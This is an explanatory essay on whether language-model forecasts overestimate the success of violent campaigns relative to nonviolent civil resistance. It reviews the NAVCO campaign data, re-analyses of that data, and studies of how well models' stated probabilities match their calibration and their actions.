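# Do AI strategic forecasts overrate coercion compared with the record of civil resistance?

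## What is being compared, and how an overestimate would show

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will estimate the odds of political events when asked. Suppose an analyst describes the Philippines of the early 1980s to one. President Ferdinand Marcos faces a communist guerrilla force, the New People's Army, which has spread to every region. He also faces a growing unarmed opposition of politicians, clergy and citizens' groups. The analyst asks how likely each is to bring down the government. *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the opening chapter of Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's 2011 book, describes how the unarmed opposition brought down Marcos, while the guerrillas never took power. After Marcos declared himself the winner of the 1986 election, his opponent Cory Aquino led a rally of two million people. A general strike and a run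 on state-controlled banks followed, part of the military sided with the opposition, and American helicopters took Marcos away to exile in Hawaii.

One case cannot show that a forecaster is biased. A forecast that favoured the guerrillas might have been reasonable given the evidence available at the time. Models are biased towards coercion if, across many such cases, their forecasts overestimate how often force and threats work, and by more than they overestimate how often the methods of unarmed movements work.

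The answer already matters to activists in practice. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) summarises a workshop of organisers, scholars and technologists held at Harvard in December 2025. The participants wanted people to stay in charge of strategy and worried that biased training data could mislead movements. The editors still expect some activists to rely too heavily on models for strategic planning.

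### Two ways of putting pressure on a government

Civil resistance, also called nonviolent resistance, is organised political struggle by unarmed people through protests, strikes, boycotts and other refusals to cooperate. It happens outside the usual channels of voting and lobbying, and often outside the law. It differs from pacifism in that most participants have had no principled commitment to nonviolence, as Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) point out in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the article they later expanded into a book.

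Civil resistance also does not depend on winning the opponent over. A general strike deprives a government of revenue, and a government whose clerks and soldiers stop obeying orders cannot govern. Gene Sharp, the political scientist who catalogued 198 methods of nonviolent action in 1973, used the phrase "nonviolent coercion" for cases where rulers still want to fight but have lost the means.

Coercion here means getting one's way by using or threatening force or other serious harm. This is narrower than Sharp's usage, which would blur the comparison with civil resistance. Civil resistance works by withdrawing cooperation. Stephan and Chenoweth make much the same distinction. In their account, nonviolent movements win "against the will of the opponent" through mass noncooperation, while violent coercion threatens physical violence. A strike therefore counts as civil resistance even if it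 ruins a factory owner.

Violent and nonviolent methods are not always easy to separate in practice. The African National Congress used both methods at different times, and in the Philippines an armed and an unarmed movement opposed the same president. Researchers who count such cases have to label each by its main method. Stephan and Chenoweth label a campaign violent if it committed a significant amount of violence.

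The Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes data (NAVCO) cover 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. A campaign is a sustained series of collective actions with a stated political goal. It can last days or years, and it differs from a riot in having recognisable leaders and often a name. Nearly all the campaigns had maximalist objectives, the term Chenoweth and Schock (2017) use in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* for removing a government, ending an occupation or seceding. The data exclude the American civil rights movement because it sought none of these. They also exclude military coups and wars between states. A state that threatens a neighbour is practising coercion too, so findings about rebels do not necessarily apply to governments.

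Success also has a technical definition, which changed between publications. In the 2008 article, a campaign succeeds if it reached its stated goal within two years of its end and had a discernible effect on the outcome. The article classes campaigns that won significant concessions short of their goal as limited successes, and codes any campaign still under way in 2006 as a failure. The book allows one year from the campaign's peak. It does not count the Greek resistance to Nazi occupation as a full success, because the Germans left as a result of the Allied victory. If someone asks a model whether a movement "will succeed" without specifying these details, the model may use a different definition of success from the dataset's.

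### How a language model comes to state a probability

A language model first learns from a very large body of writing, its training text, by predicting what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, then to the one after that, and so on. *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a 2026 audit of models used as decision-makers, gives the arithmetic for an answer made of tokens w1 to wm:

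P(answer | question) = p(w1 | question) × p(w2 | question, w1) × … × p(wm | question, w1, …, wm−1)

Suppose the product comes to 0.5 for the answer "the unarmed movement", 0.3 for "the guerrillas" and 0.2 for all other wordings together. These are the chances that the model will write those words, not the chances that Marcos falls. If a researcher instead asks for a percentage and the model writes "35%", it produces those digits in the same way as any other text.

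After this first stage, developers usually train the model further, often on human ratings of its answers. This post-training shapes the model's manner, refusals and preferences. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* notes that neither stage requires a stated probability to match how often the answer turns out right. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that post-training could lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. On political violence, the distortion could conceivably run either way, since training text crowded with wars might raise the odds a model gives for force, while post-training that rewards disapproval of violence might lower them.

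The probability a model gives can also change when it reasons about the same case again. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about each case several times and asked for probabilities after each round. About half of the variation in the answers for a single case depended on which reasoning the model had produced. A reliable test would ask each question many times and average the answers.

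### Estimate, recommendation and action

A model's estimate is the probability it states, and its recommendation is the option it advises. Developers can also set a model up as an agent, a system that takes a series of steps toward a goal with little human direction, and its action is then the option it carries out. The three can differ, which is why Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recorded forecasts, public signals and private actions separately in simulated nuclear crises.

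An agent's choice of force does not show that it expects force to work. In the standard model of decision-making, which Yamin and colleagues take as their starting point, a choice depends on how likely each outcome is and how much the chooser values it. For example, an agent might give an armed campaign a 30% chance of success and a strike campaign 45% (invented figures again). If victory is worth 100 points by either route, the strikes score 45 and the armed campaign 30, so the agent picks the strikes. If its instructions prize speed, so that a quick armed victory is worth 200, the armed campaign scores 60 and the agent picks it, though its estimates have not changed. An agent might also give armed revolt an 80% chance and still decline to plan one because its developers trained it to refuse.

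How closely a model's estimates match its choices seems to depend a good deal on the model and the task. Smolin and Wilder asked models of varying strength 16 differently worded questions about each case, with cases drawn from kidney-disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power that the researchers could extract from all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, acting at different probabilities depending on whether the researchers posed the same decision as a probability threshold, in terms of costs or as a bet. They often required better odds before they would bet.

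Results from games are less reassuring. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained probes, which are simple statistical models, on the internal activity of three open-weight models as they played games including a version of poker. In four of five tests, the probes recovered hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models' written answers did. Acting optimally on that recovered information would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, report a similar gap in simple grid worlds. Differences in capability may explain part of the disagreement with Smolin and Wilder, whose results for weaker models were also poor. But Smolin and Wilder tested single decisions, and a political strategy is a long sequence of them.

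A wrong estimate can lead to a bad decision. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own stated odds of success, but those odds were too high, which made the decisions worse.

### Defining the error

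Barkan and colleagues measured overconfidence as the average predicted success rate minus the true one. The same subtraction works for campaigns, once for each method:

bias (violent) = average probability stated for violent campaigns − share of them that succeeded

bias (nonviolent) = average probability stated for nonviolent campaigns − share of them that succeeded

A model overrates coercion relative to civil resistance when its bias for violent campaigns exceeds its bias for nonviolent ones. The table illustrates this with three imaginary models. All its figures are invented, including the success rates of 25% for violent campaigns and 50% for nonviolent ones.

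| Imaginary model | Stated odds, violent | Stated odds, nonviolent | Bias, violent | Bias, nonviolent | Violent bias minus nonviolent bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about everything | 40% | 65% | +15 points | +15 points | 0 |
| Optimist about force | 40% | 50% | +15 points | 0 | +15 points |
| Pessimist, mostly about protest | 20% | 30% | −5 points | −20 points | +15 points |

The general optimist overestimates the success of armed and unarmed campaigns by the same amount, so it has no bias toward coercion. A test limited to violent campaigns would wrongly suggest that it does. The pessimist underestimates the success of armed campaigns and ranks unarmed campaigns higher, but it still overrates coercion relative to civil resistance, because it predicts a gap of 10 points when the true gap is 25. Asking a model which method works better would not reveal this error.

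The success rate in these formulas is a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred. It depends on the reference class, the set of cases counted as comparable. Stephan and Chenoweth's overall figures are 53% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones, but only four of 41 violent campaigns for secession succeeded, and no nonviolent ones did. A model that gives an armed separatist movement a 26% chance therefore matches the rate for all violent campaigns but is some 16 points above the rate for violent secessionist ones. The base rate also depends on the period. Chenoweth and Shay find in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen since 2001. Testers have to choose the reference class before they see the model's answers, because choosing it afterwards would let them find nearly any bias.

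A model can have zero average bias and still give wrong probabilities. Suppose it gives half of all violent campaigns no chance of success and the other half a 50% chance. If a quarter of each half succeed, the average forecast matches the overall success rate, but both probabilities are wrong. Calibration is a stricter standard because it requires that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful, since a model could achieve it by giving every campaign the base rate, without distinguishing likely winners from likely losers.

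Chance also limits what a test could detect. NAVCO's early version holds 106 primarily nonviolent campaigns and roughly twice as many violent ones. If success rates are near those in the table and the campaigns are treated as independent, the gap between the two rates has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. A test of that size would probably detect a relative bias of 15 points, but probably not one of five. The true margin is wider because campaigns come in waves, as in 1989 and 2011, and so are not fully independent. A current model's training data also includes the outcome of the Philippine campaign, so a fair test needs campaigns whose outcomes the model cannot recall.

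The formulas score forecasts only for campaigns that people actually fought, using the method they chose. Movements may take up arms where the odds are already poor. A model could then be perfectly accurate about both kinds of campaign and still give bad advice to a movement choosing between them, because that movement needs to know how its own chances would change if it switched methods.

Nobody appears to have tested this directly by asking a model for the odds that each of a set of violent and nonviolent campaigns would succeed, then scoring those odds against the outcomes. One related study, *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025), adapts for language models a psychological questionnaire on violent behaviour, which measures an inclination to violence but not whether the model expects violence to succeed. The available evidence is indirect and comes from historical counts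 of campaigns and of threats between states, tests of models' political forecasts, studies of how the news covers protest and war, simulated crises, and observations of AI agents at work.

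## What counts of violent and nonviolent campaigns show

Testing whether a forecaster overrates armed campaigns requires a record of how often such campaigns have won. The best-known record is NAVCO, created by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Chenoweth had studied terrorism and civil war and at first suspected that only violent force had brought about major political change, according to the Harvard Gazette (2019). At a workshop in 2006, Chenoweth read arguments that civil resistance could work even better than armed revolt, based mostly on celebrated cases such as Poland's Solidarity movement and the fall of Marcos. Chenoweth kept thinking of failures such as Tiananmen Square and the Burmese uprising of 1988. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Stephan, who was also at the workshop, then challenged Chenoweth to design a study that would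 settle the question, and they had a rough proposal within a day.

### How the count works

Stephan and Chenoweth compiled their lists of violent and nonviolent campaigns in different ways. For armed campaigns, they relied mainly on an update of the Correlates of War, an academic database that includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They took conflicts after 2002 from a list of counterinsurgency operations. For unarmed campaigns, they had to build the list themselves by searching the literature on social movements and checking each case against encyclopedias, case studies and a specialist bibliography. Experts on nonviolent conflict then judged whether each case was a major nonviolent campaign and named any that were missing. According to Harvard Magazine, a campaign also needed at least 1,000 participants.

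Each campaign appears once, in its peak year, which is the year with the most participants or, if the numbers are unknown, the year it ended. A three-week uprising therefore counts as much as a thirty-year insurgency. West Papua's resistance to Indonesia, under way since 1964, appears in the 2008 article as a single failure. Harvard Magazine reports that even India's unarmed independence movement counts as only a partial success, because the British took more than a year to leave after its peak.

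Campaigns classed as nonviolent can also include some violence. About 40% of the nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth's later data had a violent flank, a fringe that fought the police, attacked counterprotesters or otherwise used force while most participants did not.

Of the 323 campaigns, 106 were mainly nonviolent and 217 were violent. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%, so each method won roughly 56 times, though there were about twice as many violent campaigns.

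Limited successes, such as partial autonomy or a share of power, complicate this comparison. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the count to 2019 and found 628 campaigns, 325 of them nonviolent. The 565 campaigns that had ended, violent and nonviolent, had the following outcomes.

| Outcome, 1900–2019 | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
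| Failure | 33% | 61% |

If limited successes count as wins, the success rates rise to 67% for nonviolent campaigns and 38% for violent ones. The gap widens from 25 to 29 percentage points, while the ratio falls from about 2 to 1.8. The 2020 figures also leave out unfinished campaigns, which the 2008 article had coded as failures. The headline rates hardly changed, so coding those campaigns as failures probably did not create the gap.

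A gap like this does not prove that the choice of method caused it. Stephan and Chenoweth themselves warned that movements crushed early are missing from the dataset. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) has since re-examined the evidence. So has *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026), which disputes that the evidence shows a substantial nonviolent advantage.

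### Why unarmed campaigns might win more often

In an interview with Spencer in *Civil Resistance Beats Violence*, Chenoweth argued that nonviolent methods often attract more participants, which opens up routes to power that armed groups lack. Chenoweth credits this advantage rather than nonviolence as such.

The argument starts with how hard each kind of campaign is to join. Guerrillas need recruits who are fit, willing to kill and able to disappear from ordinary life. Far more people can stay home from work for a day, boycott a shop or bang a saucepan at the window, a form of protest common in Latin America that police find hard to target. Stephan and Chenoweth describe moral and physical barriers to joining, as well as barriers of information and commitment. In the data for 1900 to 2006, nonviolent campaigns drew about four times as many participants on average as violent ones, and 20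 of the 25 largest campaigns were nonviolent.

A larger movement usually includes a wider range of people, some of whom have relatives, colleagues or customers in the government's camp. When Serbs converged on Belgrade in 2000 to demand that Slobodan Milošević leave power, police ignored an order to fire. Some said afterwards that they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. Economic elites can defect too. In South Africa, many white business owners publicly backed the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. Each defection takes away something the government needs to rule, such as armed force, money or routine administration.

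Repression can speed this up. A government that shoots armed rebels can call them terrorists and keep most of its supporters, but shooting unarmed people may backfire by bringing more people into the movement, dividing officials and provoking foreign sanctions. Soldiers also risk less by defecting to a movement that has not been killing their comrades, and officials have less reason to refuse to bargain with it.

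East Timor is one of the cases Stephan and Chenoweth use to trace these steps. Indonesia invaded the territory in 1975, and by 1980 its army had destroyed the armed resistance, along with nearly a third of the population. Xanana Gusmão, a surviving guerrilla commander, then consulted people village by village and built a broader, nonpartisan front. Its student network gradually replaced the guerrillas as the driving force. In November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession in the capital, Dili, and killed more than 200 people. A British filmmaker's footage of the massacre caused outrage around the world. Timorese activists began working with Indonesians who also wanted President Suharto out of power. After Suharto fell in 1998, his successor agreed to a referendum, and almost 80% of voters chose independence.

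The case fits the theory, but the vote came eight years after the massacre, and an Australian-led force had to intervene after pro-Indonesian militias devastated the territory. The case also shows how classification can change a finding. Stephan and Chenoweth classify East Timor as a campaign against foreign occupation. If they had classified it as secession, they could not have reported that no nonviolent secession campaign succeeded.

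Stephan and Chenoweth's statistical tests support only parts of the mechanism. They expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections by soldiers and police than violent ones, but found no statistically significant difference. Defections occurred in about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that their measure missed civil servants and other civilians, whose loyalty shifted in many of the 1989 revolutions even where the army's did not. Nonviolent campaigns did far better when security forces defected. But soldiers may also desert a government because it is already falling, and data with only one peak year per campaign cannot establish whether the defections or the government's decline came first.

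The evidence on backfire is weaker than the theory suggests. Government violence had no detectable effect on the outcome of either kind of campaign, so a crackdown did not on average help an unarmed movement. But Stephan and Chenoweth found that, among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, the ratio of full successes to failures was more than six times as high for nonviolent campaigns, after allowing for factors such as how democratic the government was. The difference in success rates is smaller than the difference in these ratios. In Chenoweth's totals to 2019, for example, nonviolent campaigns had 51 successes for every 33 failures, and violent ones had 26 for every 61. The first ratio is about 3.6 times the second, but the success rate is only about twice as high.

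### The 3.5% rule

In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth reported that no campaign in the original data had failed if at least 3.5% of the country's population took part at its peak. In the United States, 3.5% would be nearly 12 million people. The political scientist Mark Lichbach had suggested in 1995 that 5% would be enough to topple a government, but the 3.5% figure became far better known. By 2025, Harvard Magazine reported, it was all over activist websites, podcasts and Reddit threads.

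Chenoweth has become more cautious about the 3.5% participation rule. In *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (Krugman 2025), the transcript of a conversation with the economist Paul Krugman, Chenoweth named two exceptions. About 7% of Bahrain's population mobilised between 2011 and 2014, but the monarchy survived. Saudi Arabia sent troops because Bahrain's rulers feared that their own forces might defect. In Brunei in the 1960s, a rebellion of about 4,000 people, or about 4% of the population, also failed. That rebellion was armed, so it is an exception only if the rule covers violent campaigns as well as nonviolent ones. It was apparently left out of the original dataset, although it took place well within the period covered.

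The successful movements were not trying to reach 3.5% of the population. Chenoweth thinks their size reflected earlier work, such as building organisations, negotiating and winning over people who would never join a march. A movement that fills the streets for one afternoon may have done little of this work. Krugman compared the 3.5% rule to economic regularities that hold until people notice them.

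A language model that had learned the 3.5% rule as a law would have wrongly predicted a near-certain victory for Bahrain's protesters in 2011. Text about protest can therefore lead a forecaster to overrate civil resistance, so a tester should not assume that every error will favour force.

### Success rates since 2001

The original dataset ends in 2006, shortly after civil resistance's most successful years. By Chenoweth's count, nonviolent campaigns won more than 40% of the time from the 1960s until about 2010, and 65% in the 1990s. From 2010 to 2019 their success rate was below 34%, while violent campaigns won 8% of the time. Chenoweth and Shay, who updated the data with 389 campaigns from 1945 to 2013, date the start of the nonviolent decline to 2001. They also find that nonviolent campaigns drew far more people than armed ones after 1945 and suffered far fewer deaths per head.

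Both methods became less successful, and by similar amounts.

| Period | Nonviolent success | Violent success | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 (Stephan and Chenoweth) | 53% | 26% | 27 points | 2 to 1 |
| 1900–2019 (Chenoweth) | 51% | 26% | 25 points | 2 to 1 |
| 2010–2019 (Chenoweth) | under 34% | 8% | just under 26 points | about 4 to 1 |

Both success rates have fallen by a similar number of percentage points, so the gap between them has barely changed, but the ratio has doubled because the violent rate started lower. Chenoweth describes the recent record as a 4-to-1 advantage, which makes the advantage sound as if it is growing. The gap is more useful than the ratio for a movement choosing between methods. If the method alone caused the difference, choosing nonviolence would have raised the chance of winning by about 26 percentage points in the 2010s, much the same as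 over the whole period.

This stability depends on comparing the 2010s with a century-long average. If armed campaigns won about 26% of the time in the 1990s, the gap then was close to 40 points and has since shrunk. Armed campaigns have also become less common, so a single outcome can noticeably change the 8% figure. For example, if there were 25 armed campaigns in a decade, 8% would be two victories, and one more would raise the rate to 12%.

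A model that learned the original success rates and applied them to the campaigns of the 2010s would overestimate nonviolent success by at least 19 percentage points and violent success by 18. The subtraction set out earlier would then show almost no bias towards coercion, even though the model's forecast for armed campaigns was more than three times too high. A tester who looked only at the violent campaigns could mistake the effect of outdated data for a bias towards coercion.

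### Explanations for the decline

In 2020 Chenoweth put most of the blame on changes in the movements, which had become smaller. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved about 2% of the population in the 1980s and 2.7% in the 1990s, but only 1.3% after 2010. Organisers had also come to rely on demonstrations, which are easy to call at short notice on social media, and had neglected strikes and other forms of noncooperation that put more pressure on a government. A movement that assembles online may have no organisation able to plan or negotiate after a protest ends, and the police can watch it forming.

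Fringe violence grew as well. Between 30% and 35% of nonviolent movements had a violent flank from the 1970s to 2010, and more than half did in the 2010s. Chenoweth argues that such violence gives governments an excuse for indiscriminate repression and makes it harder for a movement to present its members as innocent victims. But governments also send in infiltrators to provoke violence, so smarter repression may explain some of the increase.

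Chenoweth gave less weight to three explanations from outside the movements. Governments may have become more entrenched, but observers tend to call a government strong until it falls and weak afterwards, as they did with Omar al-Bashir's in Sudan. The United States may have stopped restraining its autocratic allies, but it had often supported autocrats before. Chenoweth accepted that governments may also have learned how to handle mass protest.

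By 2025 Chenoweth was giving more weight to how governments had learned to counter nonviolent campaigns. Harvard Magazine describes rulers who train soldiers to resist appeals from a crowd, purge officers of doubtful loyalty or hand the worst of the repression to outsiders. Autocrats also help one another. Russia has sent troops to Kazakhstan, and Belarus has supplied security advisers to Venezuela. Defections by security forces have become rarer. Limited killing of nonviolent campaigners has become more common and mass killing less so, according to the Peace Science Digest's summary of an earlier article by Chenoweth. After 2007, 92% of nonviolent campaigns faced some form of lethal violence, compared with 80% between 1900 and 2006.

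Armed campaigns have also become less successful, which makes it more plausible that governments have learned to defeat both kinds, since overreliance on marches cannot explain why guerrillas lose. But the two declines may have partly separate causes. The 2008 article found that open support from a foreign state nearly tripled the ratio of successes to failures for violent campaigns and had no detectable effect on nonviolent ones, and much of that support ended when the Soviet Union collapsed. The growing number of nonviolent campaigns could also explain some of the decline in their success. Activists began 96 in the 2010s, against 60 in the decade before, and more of them may have been poorly prepared or unlikely to succeed.

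### Campaigns that are hard to classify

Published data do not yet cover the most recent campaigns. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists NAVCO 1.3, which runs to 2019, but gives no release date for version 1.4, which runs to 2021. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) Data Project* counts 627 campaigns from 1900 to 2021. That is one fewer than Chenoweth's total for the shorter period to 2019, probably because the earlier total also drew on a second dataset. In a 2022 article using version 1.4, Chenoweth found that nonviolent success rates were at their lowest in more than a century.

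NAVCO has no released outcome counts for 2022 to 2026, so a researcher testing a model on campaigns too recent to be in its training data would have to code the outcomes independently. Chenoweth and Kang's *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* may help with method and with older cases. It catalogues 2,734 episodes from 1955 to 2018, including reform campaigns that NAVCO leaves out. It relies on English-language sources, so it may miss some episodes outside English-speaking countries.

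Coding recent cases requires judgment. Syrians began a largely unarmed uprising against Bashar al-Assad in 2011, and he responded with military force and later chemical weapons. The conflict became a civil war, and rebels overthrew him in December 2024. A coder could record this as one successful violent campaign, or as a failed nonviolent campaign followed by a successful violent one. The second option lowers the nonviolent success rate. The rebels' victory might not count as a success under a rule that requires campaigns to succeed within a year of their peak, because the rebels' peak may have come long before 2024.

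In Ukraine, mass protest drove President Viktor Yanukovych from power in February 2014. Most participants were unarmed, but some fought the police with petrol bombs, so whoever codes the campaign has to decide how much violence is significant. Russia then seized Crimea and fuelled a war in the east. Under NAVCO's definition, the campaign would still count as a success because it removed the president.

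South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and backed down within hours. In Chenoweth's account, trade unions called people to parliament and threatened a general strike, which persuaded the generals and others around Yoon that the plan would fail. Parliament also voted against martial law that night and later impeached him. The campaign may count in NAVCO as a quick nonviolent success if its goal was to remove the president and the coder credits the protesters with a removal that parliament and the courts carried out, but it does not belong in the dataset if its goal was to defend the constitution.

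Differences in definition probably also explain a much gloomier figure from the Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard's Ash Center. The lab says that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. Chenoweth's 2020 article implies a failure rate of at most about two thirds, even if every partial success is counted as a defeat. The lab does not give the number of cases or define defeat. Its figure covers only movements for democracy, whereas NAVCO also includes campaigns for secession and against occupation. The lab may also count a movement as defeated if the ruler fell but democracy did not follow, an outcome usually coded as a success in NAVCO. A forecast that gives a pro-democracy movement a 30% chance of success could thus look too pessimistic against NAVCO's recent success rate, but three times too optimistic against the roughly 10%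 implied by the lab's figure.

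## How well the counts stand up to re-analysis

In their 2011 book, Chenoweth and Stephan used eight regressions to try to separate the effect of a campaign's method from other influences, such as its goal and the government it faced. These statistical models estimate how a campaign's odds of success vary with its method while holding other recorded traits constant. Dworschak reran all eight using the book's data and code.

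The estimates came out the same, apart from rounding and one typo, and all eight favoured nonviolence. But in three of them the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced a difference that large even if the method did not matter. The book's table has three stars, its mark for the strongest results, beside those three estimates. A footnote explains that the stars refer to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together. A reader who missed the footnote would think every model supported the claim.

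### One campaign short of significance

Dworschak concentrated on Model 7, the most detailed model in which nonviolence still had a significant effect. It controls for how democratic the country was, its population and power, whether the government used violence, the campaign's goal and how many people took part. Because of missing data, the model covers only 134 of the 323 campaigns. Among these, 29 of the 50 nonviolent campaigns (58%) and 23 of the 84 violent ones (27%) succeeded.

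In Model 7, a nonviolent campaign's odds of success were about 2.6 times those of an otherwise similar violent one (log-odds coefficient 0.96, standard error 0.53). With 95% confidence, the true multiple could plausibly be anything from 0.9, a slight disadvantage, to 7.4. The result is significant at the lenient 10% level but not at the usual 5% level.

Dworschak then tested what would happen if the dataset had missed some failures. Model 7 had left out 28 failed nonviolent campaigns because their records were incomplete. Dworschak filled the gaps with statistically plausible values, added campaigns drawn at random from these 28, and reran the model 10,000 times. Adding one failure was enough to make the effect of nonviolence statistically insignificant in most runs. A single campaign can change the result because the model's estimate has to shrink by only about a tenth to miss the 10% significance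 threshold.

Another check resampled the original 134 campaigns, again 10,000 times, without adding any. The estimate favoured nonviolence in 93% of the samples but was significant at the 10% level in only 28%. The data give some evidence that nonviolence works better, but they don't rule out that the two methods work equally well.

### Whether to control for the size of the crowd

Model 7 compares violent and nonviolent campaigns of the same size, which may be a mistake. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolence works largely because it attracts more people. If so, holding size constant removes much of the effect they wanted to measure. A study of whether exercise prolongs life would have the same problem if it compared only people who were equally fit.

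Leaving size out of the model creates another problem. A cause with wide support can draw large crowds, so it has less need of violence, and that support may also help it win whatever method it uses. The estimated effect of nonviolence would then include some of the effect of popularity. Dworschak concludes that size is probably both a result of the method and a reason for choosing it, so the estimate is biased whether or not the model includes size.

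The choice makes a large difference. Dworschak also estimated the effect in percentage points, using a simpler kind of regression:

| Model | Nonviolent advantage, size held constant | Nonviolent advantage, size left out |
|---|---|---|
| Model 7 | 20 points | 34 points |
| Model 8, which also allows for continent and decade | 12 points (not significant) | 26 points |

Without the control for size, the result is also much harder to overturn. The effect remained significant in most simulations even after Dworschak added up to 17 failed nonviolent campaigns to Model 7, or up to seven to Model 8.

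But an unmeasured factor could still account for the result. Dworschak calculated that if such a factor mattered as much as a campaign's goal does, neither estimate would remain statistically significant. Model 7 would fall just short, with an adjusted t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 1.95 against a threshold of about 1.98. The estimated advantage would be smaller but still positive.

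Dworschak concludes that the book does not provide robust statistical evidence that civil resistance works better, and that the results suggest at most that the methods are equally effective. The second conclusion is hard to support with these data, because with only 134 campaigns, a real and sizeable advantage could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

Crabtree and Holbein are harsher about the original work. They find that the book misreported some results in ways that made the data appear to support civil resistance when they did not, and that other results do not hold up after modest changes to the models. They dispute that nonviolence has a strong advantage everywhere but, like Dworschak, do not claim that it backfires.

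### Failures that left few traces

The dataset may have missed some failed nonviolent campaigns. A campaign that topples a government gets recorded whatever its methods. A failed insurgency usually leaves a record too, because people count battles and deaths. But a failed strike movement in a country with few foreign reporters may leave almost no record. Researchers call this problem undercoverage, or the streetlight effect.

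The book's sources make the problem more likely. The lists of wars were fairly systematic, but Dworschak writes that for unarmed campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan relied mainly on three works that were not meant to be complete. One was a study of transitions from autocracy to democracy, which naturally features movements that won. Another discussed selected cases, and the third was a bibliography of English-language material available in British libraries.

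The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq checked the dataset's coverage of South America in 2015 and, as Dworschak reports, found 13 missing campaigns that seemed to meet the criteria. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied in 2016 that the first version of a dataset commonly misses some cases, and that Lehoucq may have applied different criteria. In 2020 the sociologist Alexei Anisin called the data "adversely incomplete" because they left out both successful violent revolutions and failed nonviolent ones.

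One missing campaign can cost Model 7 its significance, but closing the gap in the raw success rates would take far more. Each method won about 56 times, in 106 nonviolent campaigns and 217 violent ones. If m is the number of missing nonviolent failures, the two rates are equal when

56 / (106 + m) = 56 / 217, so m = 111.

The dataset records about 50 nonviolent failures, and it would have to have missed more than two out of every three for the raw success rates of nonviolent and violent campaigns to be equal. Even among the 134 campaigns in Model 7, it would take about 56 extra nonviolent failures to equalise the rates. In the full dataset, a simple comparison of the two rates would stop being significant at the 5% level before they became equal, after roughly 50 added failures.

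Chenoweth and Stephan ran their own stress test, treating half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and reported that even this did not make violence the more effective method. Reclassifying that many campaigns, about 108 of 217, would still erase the nonviolent advantage, because it would lower the nonviolent success rate to 26%, level with the violent rate. Dworschak objects that the test compares only raw success rates and doesn't account for other differences between campaigns.

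Lowering the nonviolent success rate from 53% to 26% would take 111 missing failures, and Lehoucq found eight on one continent. Adding all 11 of his nonviolent cases, three of which succeeded, lowers the rate to 50%. Further cases with the same 27% success rate could not lower it to 26%, however many were added.

Chenoweth's 2020 count suggests that the original list of 106 nonviolent campaigns did not miss mostly failures. The 2020 count lists 325, about 96 of which began in the 2010s. That leaves some 229 from earlier years, and since only a few can date from 2007 to 2009, most of the earlier additions come from the period the original list covered. If these had been mostly failures, the success rate should have dropped sharply, but it was still 51%, even with the poor results of the 2010s included. Campaigns that are still missing may have done worse, however, because the ones researchers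 found later had evidently left some trace.

Missing failures could also make an accurate forecaster look biased. Suppose NAVCO omits 30 failed nonviolent campaigns, and the true success rate is 41%. A model that gave nonviolent campaigns a 41% chance on average would be accurate, but its forecasts would be 12 points below the rate in the dataset, so a tester could easily conclude, wrongly, that it underrates civil resistance.

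### Riots and armed wings

Sorting campaigns into two groups hides a lot of stone-throwing. *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (Anisin, 2020) uses four groups and adds nineteenth-century campaigns and others that earlier researchers had left out.

| Type of campaign | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 48% |
| Unarmed violence, such as rioting | 61% |
| Reactive unarmed violence, in response to violence by the state | 60% |
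| Fully violent | 30% |

Anisin concluded that nonviolent campaigns succeed less than half the time. But fully violent campaigns succeeded much less often, so the figures give little support to a forecaster that favours guerrillas. They more strongly challenge the idea that a movement must keep its fringe from fighting the police.

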